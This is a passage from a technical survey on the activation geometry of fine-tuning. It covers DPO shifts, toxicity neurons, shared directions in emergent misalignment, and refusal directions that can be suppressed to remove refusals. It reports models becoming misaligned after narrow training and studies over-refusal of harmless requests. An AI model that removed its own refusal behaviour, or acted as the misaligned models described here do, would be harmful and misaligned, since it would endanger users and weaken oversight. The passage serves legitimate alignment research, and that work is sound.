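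The experiment can provide evidence about the lengths of the shifts, which cosine similarity ignores. Shifts of (1, 0) and (3, 0) both have a cosine of 1 with their average, (2, 0), but subtracting that average overshoots on the first prompt and falls short on the second. A close return to base behaviour on most prompts would suggest that the shifts have similar lengths. Average scores can miss differences in length, though, because overshooting and undershooting can cancel out, and two models can get the same toxicity score with quite different answers. Comparing the edited model's token probabilities with the base model's on each prompt would be a stricter test.

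Raina and colleagues also leave unclear which vector they subtracted, because they use v⋆ for the average activation shift in one place and for a difference between token embeddings in others. If they subtracted an embedding difference, the return to base behaviour would be more surprising, because that vector need not match the shift. The companion experiment added an embedding difference, v, to the base model's activations, and its result is less surprising. Adding λv raises the preferred token's lead by λ times the squared length of v, so some improvement in matching the preferences follows from the arithmetic.

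Their title says that preference training teaches models "to behave, not to believe". Even a perfect cosine similarity would not establish that, because the experiments measure outputs and the geometry of activations, not belief.

### Controls that would settle the question

*D-STEER* reports no comparison with random directions, with SFT or with prompts on other topics. A sound test of a shared shift needs these three comparisons and two more.

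- Separate prompts for the average and the cosines. Raina and colleagues used prompts held out from training, but their formulas take both quantities from the same set. This inflates the cosines only slightly unless the set is small: with 100 perpendicular shifts of equal length, each has a cosine of 0.1 with the average.
- Other topics. Chat prompts share a format, and fine-tuning may shift them all alike for that reason. Computer code, encyclopedia text and harmful requests would show how far the shift extends.
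- Random directions of the same length. Subtracting almost any large vector can make answers worse, and a drop in alignment scores may simply reflect that damage. The random vectors should resemble real activations, because a model may ignore a purely random one. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, therefore used differences between a model's activations at two random positions in chat text.
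- An SFT model trained from the same base on the preferred answers. If its shifts are just as consistent, the consistency has little to do with DPO.
- Earlier layers. There, a subtracted vector has to pass through later layers that training has also changed, so a return to base behaviour is no longer close to automatic.

*SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) provides part of the comparison with SFT. It measured the activation geometry of four SFT runs and four DPO runs with the same base model, LoRA rank, batch size and number of steps. The two sets of results didn't overlap, so the methods, as people usually run them, affect activation geometry differently. But DPO had a lower learning rate, which by itself makes its shift smaller, and the comparison doesn't test whether either method shifts activations the same way on every prompt.

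### Copying activations between models

Activation patching is a more direct way to find where a behaviour arises. An experimenter runs two models on the same text, copies a layer's activations from one into the other, and lets the second model finish the computation. Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, did this with the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B on 80 pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and measured how much patching raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

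Copying the tuned model's middle-layer activations into the base model raised the preferred answer's lead, and the gain increased with the proportion of tuned activations used. Random noise had almost no effect. In one layer, an approximation built from four directions worked as well as the full activations, with an average log-probability gain of 161.6, compared with 160.3 for the full activations.

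This result doesn't show that the shift has low rank, because the four directions came from the tuned activations rather than from the difference between the models, and activations can have a few dominant directions before any fine-tuning. The paper also gives two incompatible figures for how much of the variance the four directions capture, about 15 per cent in the text and 98.6 per cent in a table. Its other evidence for localisation is a regression predicting the gain from the size of each layer's shift. Only layer 8 had a nonzero coefficient, and it was negative, meaning that larger shifts went with smaller gains.

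The reverse experiment, which matters more for undoing fine-tuning, copied the base model's activations into the tuned model and barely changed its preferences. If the tuned behaviour depended on a shift in one middle layer, restoring the old activations there should have removed it. The later layers evidently kept or rebuilt it. So even when a shift is enough to produce a behaviour in the base model, reversing it may not remove that behaviour from the tuned model. Chaudhury says the tuned model was trained with supervised fine-tuning, but a figure labels it DPO, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of preference training.

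### How DPO makes a model less toxic

The most detailed accounts of what DPO does inside a model concern toxic language. Each transformer layer contains thousands of neurons. A neuron's input vector determines how strongly it responds to the current activations, and the neuron then adds its output vector to those activations, scaled by that response.

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained a linear classifier on GPT-2 Medium's activations to recognise toxic comments, then looked for neurons whose output vectors pointed in the classifier's direction. Many of these neurons promoted swear words and insults. The researchers then fine-tuned the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations of Wikipedia sentences. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

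Preference training did not remove the toxic neurons. Every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its version before training, but small changes across many earlier neurons added up to an offset that moved the activations out of the region where the toxic neurons respond. In a plot of layer 19, the activations for different prompts moved in much the same way. However, one axis of the plot was the average shift, and the plot does not quantify how closely the individual shifts agree with it.

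Based on this account, Lee and colleagues tried to undo the effect of DPO by multiplying the input vectors of seven toxic neurons in the DPO model by ten, so that the neurons responded again despite the offset. Toxicity rose to 0.458, about the original level, with no loss of fluency. The edit reversed the behaviour without restoring the original weights, since it added a new change on top of those DPO had made. Lee and colleagues don't report what the same edit does to the original GPT-2, so some of the toxicity may come from the amplification itself and not from undoing DPO.

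Each neuron in Llama-2 7B has a gate that can block its output. DPO reduced the toxic neurons' activity through these gates and the signals they control, with no sign of the offset seen in GPT-2. Forcing eight gates open raised toxicity from 0.138 to 0.217, and tripling the gated signals raised it to 0.244. Toxicity was 0.359 before DPO, so these edits restored about 36 and 48 per cent of what DPO had removed.

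Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, found that lower activation in toxic neurons explains only a small part of DPO's effect on toxicity. They trained four models with DPO, then set selected neurons in each original model to their average post-DPO activations. The 256 neurons most aligned with toxicity accounted for 24 per cent of DPO's toxicity reduction in GPT-2 Medium, 17 per cent in Mistral-7B, 3 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5 per cent in Gemma-2-2B.

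Most of the effect came from tiny changes in very many neurons. Just over half of all neurons moved the activations away from toxicity after DPO, and most of the others moved them towards it, leaving a net reduction in toxicity. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that reduced toxicity into four groups, by whether their output vectors pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether their activations had been positive or negative. They patched all four groups together, and separately subtracted the toxicity classifier's direction from the last layer. The table shows average toxicity scores.

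| Model | Original | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | Four groups patched | One vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.310 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.335 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.350 |

Patching all four groups did better than DPO in two models because it left out the neurons that had moved the wrong way.

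A change spread over many neurons can still be a change in one direction, because all the neurons in a layer add to the same activations. If one neuron adds an extra (0.1, 0) and another an extra (0, 0.1), the result is a shift of (0.1, 0.1), which is a single vector. Yang and colleagues show that the effect is not confined to a few neurons. This finding does not show whether the effect varies between prompts, so it does not refute the steering-vector account.

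The results partly favour a shared shift across prompts. The patches used activations averaged over all 1,199 test prompts, so they contained nothing specific to any one prompt, yet they reproduced at least 85 per cent of DPO's effect. Subtracting a single vector reproduced between 50 per cent of the effect (in Mistral) and 94 per cent (in Gemma). But toxicity is a favourable case for finding a shared shift, because all the test prompts were of one kind and the training pairs differed mainly in one quality. Even here, one vector may be too simple a description. When the researchers split toxicity in GPT-2 into three directions, many neurons pushed towards toxicity along one direction and away from it along another.

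### How much of preference learning fits in one vector

General preference data is broader than toxicity data, and a fixed vector does much worse on it. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues, 2025) used UltraFeedback, a varied collection of instructions with preferred and rejected answers, and trained with SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. It compared full fine-tuning of Gemma-2-2B with two edits to the activations at layer 12, one that added the same vector at every token and one that used a small trained network, or adapter, to choose a different adjustment for each input.

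| Method | Preference loss |
|---|---|
| Original model | 6.99 |
| Fixed vector, averaged from activations | 5.64 |
| Fixed vector, averaged from sparse features | 5.39 |
| Input-dependent adapter | 2.58 |
| Full fine-tuning | 2.19 |

The better fixed vector achieved a third of the improvement from full fine-tuning, while the adapter achieved 92 per cent at the same layer. This is good evidence that the adjustment needs to depend on the input, though it doesn't show how well the best possible fixed vector would do. Ferrao and colleagues built theirs by averaging the difference between activations on preferred and rejected answers. They didn't train a vector to minimise the loss or, like Raina and colleagues, use the average shift between the original and fine-tuned models.

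The fixed vector's own contribution may even be less than a third. When the researchers raised the coefficient from 0.1 to 2 on the vector built directly from activations, the loss fell only from 5.69 to 5.64. Nearly all of the drop from the original model's 6.99 had therefore already occurred at 0.1, the smallest coefficient. A real effect of the vector would normally grow more evenly as the coefficient increased. One possible explanation is that the original model's score came from a slightly different set-up.

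A low preference loss also doesn't guarantee good answers. The adapter's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model judges answers, fell from 8.5 to 1.0 per cent. The adapter seems to have lowered the loss mainly by changing style. Switching off its adjustments to features for formatting and punctuation raised the loss from 2.58 to 5.12, while switching off those for concepts such as honesty and safety raised it only to 2.63. The feature labels came from an automated classifier that agreed only moderately with human annotators. Still, if preference training works largely by changing style, a large shared shift could reflect that change, as in the example of politeness and refusal.

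How well a vector works also depends on the behaviour. *MetaSteer* used DPO to train adapters that steer a model towards a named concept, then compared the average shift for each of 150 concepts with a conventional steering vector for the same concept. Across six models, the two agreed better for broad changes, such as switching language or output format, than for changes that depend on context, such as how a text frames an argument. Refusal has features of both, because its wording is often formulaic but the decision to refuse depends on what the user asked. Where a conventional vector agrees poorly with the average shift, a different fixed vector might still work better.

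### Traces on unrelated text

If a shift is shared across prompts, it should also appear on text unrelated to the training. Minder and colleagues looked for such shifts in 33 models with 1 to 32 billion weights, each fine-tuned for a narrow purpose. Some had learned false facts from synthetic documents, others had learned to give bad medical or financial advice, and one had learned to express a preference for cats from sequences of numbers alone.

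The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its predecessor on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and averaged the difference in their middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. These averages revealed the subject of the training. For example, adding one of them to the activations of the model trained on financial advice made it answer a request for a joke with a pitch for high-growth stocks. An AI agent that saw these results and could ask the models five questions identified the broad purpose of the training in 91 per cent of cases. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it in 39 per cent, even with 50 questions.

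They also tested whether the shift affects what the model predicts. On each text, they replaced only the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along the average shift with the corresponding part from the original model. Predictions of the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models. Predictions of ordinary web text improved in the Qwen and Llama models, so the shift had been making those predictions worse. In the Gemma model they got slightly worse, but no more than when the researchers replaced a random direction. This is much better causal evidence than subtraction at the last layer, because the experiment intervenes in a middle layer and includes a random baseline. The experiment shows that the shared part of the shift affects predictions, but it doesn't measure how much of each shift is shared.

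The traces probably arise because the training data is narrow. When every training example concerns cake baking, a model can lower its loss by making cake-related output more likely in every context, and no example penalizes this when the topic is irrelevant. Adding one web document for every ten training documents weakened the traces considerably. In one small Llama model, it removed them almost entirely, though the model also learned the false facts less well.

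Broad chat training left few or no readable traces. That fits the weak performance of a fixed vector on UltraFeedback, but it makes cosines above 0.9 after DPO on general chat data more surprising. Both findings can still be true, because Minder and colleagues tested whether the average shift reveals the subject of the training, and a shift towards a chat assistant's tone or layout could be highly consistent without revealing any subject. Measuring the cosines on plain web text, before and after DPO on chat data, would show whether such a shift extends beyond conversations.

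## Whether separate fine-tuning runs share a direction

Training a model on narrow data can shift its activations even on unrelated text. If runs on different data produced the same shift, someone could measure it in one model and remove it from another without either model's earlier weights. Researchers have tested this idea mainly on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad data starts to misbehave on unrelated questions.

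Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on programming answers that contained security flaws. The model then suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and argued for eradicating humanity. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers in 20 per cent of samples from eight selected questions and 6 per cent from a broader set of 48. When the same flawed code was presented as material for a security course, most of the effect went away. Other groups have since produced the effect by fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. They usually have a second language model score each answer's alignment from 0 to 100, and count coherent answers that score below 30 as misaligned.

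Two models with the same rate of misaligned answers may have learned different things. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and scored eight behaviours separately, including deception, sycophancy and dangerous content. Models with nearly the same overall rate often differed a lot in which behaviours had increased. Researchers therefore have to look inside the models to find out whether two runs made the same change.

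### How to compare two runs

The usual method starts with pairs of answers to the same question, one misaligned and one aligned. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, ran 50 such pairs through a fine-tuned model and averaged the activations at each layer over the tokens of each answer. If mᵢ is the average for the misaligned answer to question i, and aᵢ the average for the aligned one, the misalignment direction is

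v = (1/50) Σ (mᵢ − aᵢ)

Unlike an activation shift, v is the difference between activations on two texts in the same model, so any vector that fine-tuning added to every activation would cancel out. But v also includes any difference in style or subject between the two sets of answers. And two models fine-tuned from the same original will have similar directions when given the same pairs, even if neither training run changed much.

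The weights of two runs can also be compared. An experimenter takes the k strongest singular directions of each run's weight difference and asks how far the two sets span the same space. With each set stored as the perpendicular, unit-length columns of a matrix, U₁ and U₂, a common measure is

overlap = ‖U₁ᵀU₂‖² / k

where the double bars stand for the Frobenius norm. The overlap is 1 for identical spaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. Its meaning depends on the number of dimensions, d, because two random spaces have an average overlap of k/d. Two planes in ordinary three-dimensional space that meet at a right angle have an overlap of 0.5, which is less than the 0.67 expected by chance. For four directions among 5,120, chance is only 0.0008.

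Two LoRA runs that share a random seed can have overlapping weight changes even if their training data differ, so chance is also the wrong baseline for comparing them. LoRA usually starts one of its two thin matrices from random numbers and the other from zero, and runs with the same seed start with the same random matrix.

In a transfer test, the experimenter checks whether a direction v from one run affects the behaviour of a model from another. They scale v to length 1 and replace the second model's activations h with h − (h·v)v, which removes only the component along v. If the second run's own direction has a cosine of 0.8 with v, this shortens a shift along that direction by 40 per cent. If misalignment falls by much more than 40 per cent, either the behaviour depends mainly on the component the runs share or it stops once the shift drops below some threshold.

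### Evidence that the runs agree

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, extracted a direction from each of several fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Nadaf reports that the cosine similarities between directions from different runs were above 0.8 in all but four layers. Removing one model's direction at every layer cut its misaligned answers from 17 to 0.25 per cent, and removing it at a single layer cut them to 4 per cent. Removing the same direction in two models trained on other data with different LoRA set-ups cut their misalignment by 78 and 90 per cent.

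Arturi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that narrow fine-tuning on different tasks changes overlapping low-rank subspaces of the weights (*Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior*). This supports a common mechanism if the overlap is greater than between harmless runs with the same settings.

Haseeb and Tahir traced the agreement to particular attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on the medical, financial and sports data, then ranked 368 heads in each model by how far each one moved the original model's activations towards that run's misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three runs, compared with about 0.001 expected from random rankings. However, heads just before the layer where the researchers took their measurements may rank highly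 after any kind of training.

Replacing the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the original model reduced misaligned answers from 38.9 to 22.9 per cent in the medical model, from 50.7 to 12.5 in the financial one and from 41.7 to 11.1 in the sports one. Replacing random heads in the same layers left the rates at 33.5, 55.3 and 42.6 per cent. The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable across models. Copying their outputs from one fine-tuned model into another restored, on average, 59 to 119 per cent of the effect that the second model's own heads had on its preference for misaligned answers. These tests used only nine prompts, and all three training sets consisted of advice.

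### A cosine of 0.04

Soligo and colleagues also trained an adapter of rank 1, which can move a layer's output along only one line. The direction of that line, called the "write" vector, had a cosine of only 0.04 with the misalignment direction. Nadaf calculates that this is about 2.9 standard deviations above what random vectors would give, so the two are related. But they are almost perpendicular, with only 0.16 per cent of the write vector's squared length lying along the misalignment direction.

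Although the cosine is low, the direction still contributes to what the adapter does. Removing it from the adapter's own output lowered misalignment from 17 to 13 per cent, a large effect for such a small part of that output. The activation differences became more alike in later layers, with a cosine of 0.42 by layer 40. These layers evidently turn part of the adapter's output into movement along the misalignment direction.

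The gap is a serious obstacle, though, for anyone who wants to undo the training by editing weights. Nadaf built a small set of directions from the original Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, before any harmful training. For each direction, Nadaf ran the same text through the model twice, attributing it once to a reckless writer and once to a careful one. In three published misaligned models, 0.3 per cent of the weight change lay along these directions, and subtracting that part didn't reduce misalignment.

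When Nadaf removed the directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero (removing random directions left them at 27.5 per cent). But preventing the weights from changing along the same directions had no effect (26.6 per cent, against 26.7 without the restriction). Removing the directions from the activations also stopped the model from learning the bad advice it was being trained on, so it may have removed a broader ability to play a reckless character. Removing them only after training reduced the misalignment by about 36 per cent.

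### Advice and code

The datasets behind the cosines above 0.8 share a format as well as harmful content. In the medical, financial and sports data, a user asks for advice and an assistant replies in ordinary prose. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested whether the agreement extends to other formats. They rewrote the medical dataset as programming tasks in which a function returns the same bad advice. They also rewrote a dataset of unpopular tastes this way, in which the assistant says, for example, that it likes out-of-tune recorder solos. The table shows the cosine between misalignment directions, averaged over layers.

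| Model | Pair of training sets | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice, financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice, insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice, insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice, unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice, the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice, unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

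The fifth row is the most informative because only the format changes. Its cosine is 0.46, well below the 0.80 between two chat datasets about unrelated subjects. Changing the format, whether from advice to code or from code to advice, also cut misalignment by 52.5 per cent on average. This complicates the comparison a little, because the estimate of the direction is less certain when a model gives fewer misaligned answers.

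Transfer also failed. Removing the Olmo medical model's own direction lowered its misaligned answers from 4.48 to 1.30 per cent, but removing the insecure-code model's direction from it raised them to 15.28 per cent. The slightly negative cosine between the two directions can't explain the rise, because removing a direction eliminates movement both ways along it. If behaviour depended only on the medical direction, removing a nearly perpendicular one should have changed little. The code direction may contain something that was limiting the medical model's misalignment. However, this is a single case, and Li and colleagues list no random direction for comparison, so the rise might also be a side effect of disturbing the model.

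Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, ran a similar test on Qwen2.5-32B. Removing the medical model's own direction cut misaligned answers from 21.4 to 9.8 per cent. Removing a random direction made no difference, and removing the code direction didn't reduce misalignment either. Both studies therefore contradict the idea that one direction works for every dataset, although Soligo and colleagues' transfers show that a direction can work across some datasets.

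Response length in the training data can also mislead. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that retrained models looked resistant to further misalignment because their good and bad training answers differed in length, and that the resistance disappeared once the lengths matched.

### How a shared starting model produces agreement

Soligo and colleagues compared only models fine-tuned from one released checkpoint. Nadaf points out that their runs are therefore independent across datasets but not across base models. A shared starting model can make runs look alike even when training changed their weights in unrelated ways.

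To first order, fine-tuning shifts the activations on input x by J(x)Δ, where Δ is the weight change and J(x) is the Jacobian of the activations with respect to the weights. J(x) is the same for every run from the same checkpoint. Suppose it has rows (3, 0) and (0, 0.1), and two runs change the weights by (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular. The activation shifts are then (3, 0.1) and (3, −0.1), with a cosine of 0.998. Because J(x) amplifies the first component and shrinks the second, almost any training would appear to share a direction in activations.

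Whitening corrects for this by rescaling activations so that they vary equally in every direction. If activations in the example normally vary by 3 units along one axis and 0.1 along the other, the whitened shifts are (1, 1) and (1, −1) again, with a cosine of 0.

Drake and Eberstadt applied whitening to misalignment directions from fine-tuning on insecure code and the three kinds of advice. The cosine between the financial and sports directions fell from 0.57 to 0.04. Cosines for the six pairs ranged from 0.03 to 0.27 after whitening, compared with 0.75 to 0.84 for separate runs on the same code data, so randomness in training doesn't explain the low values. Every pair's cosine was above the level for a direction unrelated to misalignment, so the directions share a small component.

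Drake and Eberstadt's strongest pair was code and medical advice, at 0.27, ahead of medical and financial advice, at 0.12. Li and colleagues found the opposite order in Olmo. The two studies used different models and measures. Drake and Eberstadt also took the code direction from a LoRA run but the other three from full fine-tuning. Until someone measures the same models both ways, format is a good explanation of the raw cosines but not of the whitened ones.

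A low whitened cosine also doesn't rule out a useful common edit, because later layers take the unwhitened activations as input and may respond mostly to the axes along which these vary most. Drake and Eberstadt added a code-derived direction to the activations of a model that shared only pre-training with the direction's source. About 2.8 per cent of answers became misaligned, against 1.1 per cent with random directions. But the effect of a transferred direction depends on the model that receives it. In the ordinary instruction-tuned model, the same direction produced no misaligned answers in 800 attempts, while a direction built within that model by contrasting instructions raised the rate to 11.5 per cent at the same strength.

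The starting model also helps determine where misalignment appears. Li and colleagues measured the distance between each test prompt's activations and the average training prompt's activations in the original model. The smaller the distance, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness over 12 combinations of model and dataset. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) similarly found that fine-tuning shifted the activations of training and test prompts in more similar directions when those activations had overlapped beforehand. Two datasets with similar activations in the original model may therefore produce similar changes even if neither activates a general tendency to do harm.

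### Separating harmful training from training in general

Two harmful fine-tuning runs may shift a model in similar directions because of changes that harmless runs also produce. Suppose fine-tuning on bad medical advice shifts activations by (10, 3), fine-tuning on bad financial advice shifts them by (10, −3), and fine-tuning on good advice on either subject shifts them by (10, 0). The two harmful shifts have a cosine similarity of 0.83, but subtracting the shift from good advice leaves (0, 3) and (0, −3), which point in opposite directions.

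Drake and Eberstadt found a large common shift when they fine-tuned the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on secure and insecure code, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning. All four versions moved back towards the base model, with cosines between 0.75 and 0.80. Only the LoRA version trained on insecure code also moved along the misalignment direction, with a cosine of 0.11, or about 1 per cent of the squared shift. On a separate set of texts, that cosine was slightly negative, though still higher than for secure code. Even if a shared misalignment direction controls the behaviour, it can be a very small part of the change from fine-tuning.

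Misalignment depended on both the training method and the data. LoRA fine-tuning on insecure code gave 3.4 per cent misaligned answers, while full fine-tuning on the same examples gave 0.3 per cent and moved the activations away from the misalignment direction. With bad medical advice, both methods gave more than 20 per cent. A direction found in LoRA runs may therefore be absent from a model fully fine-tuned on the same data.

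Nadaf compared the activation shifts of the three published advice models and found a sharing score of 0.90, where 1 means complete agreement, against 0.11 for random adapters of matching size. Random adapters haven't learned to answer questions, however, so this control can't rule out a shift common to all advice training. Another of his experiments used harmless data as the control. Training on bad data from four domains raised the log-probability of a set of misaligned answers by 128.2 on average, and training on the same amount of harmless data raised it by 115.2, so most of the increase came from fine-tuning in general. Yet the model trained on bad data gave misaligned answers 26.9 per cent of the time, against 1.0 per cent for the model trained on harmless data.

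The best control for a run fine-tuned on harmful answers is a second run with the same prompts and random seed but good answers. Domingues and colleagues trained such controls for 12 of their 13 datasets and found almost no increase in misaligned behaviour in them. They compared behaviour, but the same design would work for comparing directions.

| Comparison of activation shifts | What a high cosine would indicate |
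|---|---|
| Bad medical advice, two random seeds | The most agreement to expect between runs |
| Bad and good medical advice | An effect of the subject, format or fine-tuning itself |
| Bad medical advice as chat and as code, each minus its good twin | A harmful part that survives a change of format |
| Bad medical and bad financial advice, each minus its good twin | A harmful part that the subjects share |

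Subtracting aligned from misaligned answers already cancels a uniform shift, so misalignment directions need a different control. This control runs the same pairs of answers through the original model and the good twin. If these give the same direction as the harmful models, the direction describes how the original model distinguishes the two kinds of answer, and harmful training at most made the model use it more. There is some evidence for this in the base version of Qwen2.5-32B, where Drake and Eberstadt's direction could already rank a misaligned answer above an aligned one about 89 per cent of the time. Haseeb and Tahir replaced the medical model's five heads in a model trained on good medical advice, and its preference between answers barely changed. This suggests the heads matter specifically after harmful training, but the check covered only ten pairs.

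These cosines can't compare models from separate pre-training runs, because entry 500 of one model's activations has no particular relation to entry 500 of another's. Researchers instead have to repeat all the comparisons within each base model and see whether the pattern recurs. Li and colleagues did part of this. In both Olmo and Qwen, they found high agreement among advice and chat datasets and low agreement between those datasets and code, so neither result is specific to one checkpoint.

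## How much of safety training lies along a few directions

Refusal is the best-known trained behaviour that seems to depend on one direction. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found that suppressing a single direction in the activations removes most refusals of harmful requests in many open chat models. This result doesn't come from comparing models before and after safety training, so it doesn't measure the activation shift or the weight difference that the training produced. A behaviour can also depend on one direction even if training changed much else. For example, in the two-weight model f = w1·w2, setting w1 to zero removes the output, however much training changed w2.

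### How many directions control refusal

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) defines the steering dimensionality of a behaviour as the smallest number of directions that reliably control it. For refusal, adding the directions should make the model refuse harmless requests, and suppressing them should stop refusals that would otherwise occur. Control should also improve with each extra direction up to that number and then level off, while the answers stay coherent. The paper tests sets of one, two, three and five directions on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

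One direction was enough to control refusals that come from safety training, and more directions added little. Different ways of finding the direction gave similar control, so it isn't unique. Even five directions failed to control refusal in general. Suppressing them barely affected Llama's refusals, while in Qwen it stopped some refusals but also made the answers less coherent. The directions for safety refusals had little effect on general refusals.

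However, the "general" refusals came from an instruction to turn down every request, including harmless ones such as a question about nuclear fission. A model that refuses for this reason is following instructions, which probably involves much more of the model than deciding to refuse a harmful request. The experiment shows that one direction doesn't control every answer that reads like a refusal, but it is weaker evidence that refusing harmful requests needs many directions.

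*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared more natural kinds of refusal and found a direction for each of 11 categories, including hate speech, requests beyond the model's abilities, questions too vague to answer, and harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular. Yet adding any of the 11 had much the same effect on how often the model refused. As the strength of the added direction increased, the model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for missing details.

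Removing the directions revealed larger differences between their effects. Without the safety direction, the model made almost no safety refusals but still refused about 30 to 50 per cent of requests in the categories unrelated to safety. Removing a direction averaged over all 11 categories weakened refusals of every kind. The directions therefore seem to have both a shared component that controls whether the model refuses and a component specific to each category.

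### Recognising harm and admitting ignorance

To refuse a harmful request, a model has to recognise the harm and then decline, and these two steps seem to use different directions. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) measured a cosine of only 0.16 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The harmfulness direction clearly separated harmful from harmless requests, with the averages of the two groups about five standard deviations apart. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, found that harmfulness can remain readable in a model's activations even when the model doesn't refuse. Suppressing refusal therefore needn't remove the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

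The refusal direction also isn't exclusive to safety. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared safety refusals with "I don't know" answers. The researchers wrote 213 sets of four closely matched requests. Each set had one request about something unknowable, such as a fictional person's phone number, one for something unsafe or private, and an answerable version of each. They tested three chat models and a further-trained version of each model.

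At the layer where the directions for the two kinds of refusal were most similar, their cosines were 0.70 to 0.79. Son and colleagues report that each direction had a component of 0.92 to 0.95 along the line midway between them, but this follows from the cosines and isn't separate evidence. The two kinds of refusal diverged in the last layers, where one became associated with words about uncertainty and availability and the other with words about law and privacy. Son and colleagues conclude that the model determines that it will refuse before it determines the grounds.

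A linear classifier trained to recognise the unsafe requests also classified 80 to 86 per cent of the unknowable and answerable requests correctly. A classifier trained to separate unknowable from answerable requests scored only 58 to 63 per cent at recognising unsafe ones, where guessing would give 50. Son and colleagues think that safety refusals rely more on the shared component. But the second classifier may just have learned to recognise fictional names, which are easy to spot, rather than anything about refusal. In either case, an edit that suppresses the shared component may also make a model less likely to refuse unknowable requests.

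### Repetitive refusals in the training data

Many safety datasets teach refusal with answers that begin the same way, often with "I'm sorry". *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) argues that this repetition helps concentrate refusal in one direction.

The argument starts with the first word of the answer. SFT pushes the last layer's activations towards the output embedding of the target token, so if every refusal starts with the same token, the training examples all push in similar directions. Labunets measures the variety of openings by building a matrix with one row per example and a 1 in the column of that example's first token. If f is the share of examples that start with the most common token, then

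stable rank = 1/f

The stable rank is 1 if every refusal starts with "I", 2 if half of them do and no other opening is more common, and 16 if the refusals are evenly divided among 16 openings. Another theorem limits how much the stable rank can change going back through the network. It assumes that each layer acts on all prompts through the same matrix, which real layers don't do, so experiments are needed to establish the link to the model's internal states.

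Labunets used OLMo-2-1B, a small open model with published checkpoints from each stage of training. The base version refused very little. After SFT, the model refused nearly every harmful test prompt, and suppressing one direction removed some of these refusals. Suppression removed many more after DPO and RLVR, although the direction had hardly changed since SFT. The stages used different data and objectives, so we can't tell from this comparison which of these differences mattered.

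The refusal direction also partly resembles the effect of refusal training. Small training steps towards refusals and steps towards other answers moved the activations opposite ways along this direction. The main direction of the steps towards refusals had an average cosine of 0.56 with the refusal direction. Labunets also measured each harmful prompt's activations relative to the average for harmless prompts and found stable ranks of about 1 to 3. The leading direction's share of the total squared length is 1 divided by the stable rank, so at a stable rank of 3, two-thirds lies along other directions.

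The strongest evidence comes from an experiment that changed only the wording of the refusals. Labunets trained copies of the model to refuse the same 40 harmless chemistry questions, using refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first tokens. He compared the copies at the point where each first refused at least 60 per cent of the questions. Copies trained on more varied first tokens had activations with a higher stable rank, and suppressing a single direction removed fewer of their refusals. Because the questions were the same, differences in subject can't explain the result.

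Refusal is therefore concentrated in one direction partly because of the training data. Varying the openings might make a model's refusals harder to remove with one small edit. But the experiment used one small model, and Labunets didn't test suppressing several directions at once. He also thinks varied wording is unlikely to be a complete defence.

### Does safety have its own subspace in the weights?

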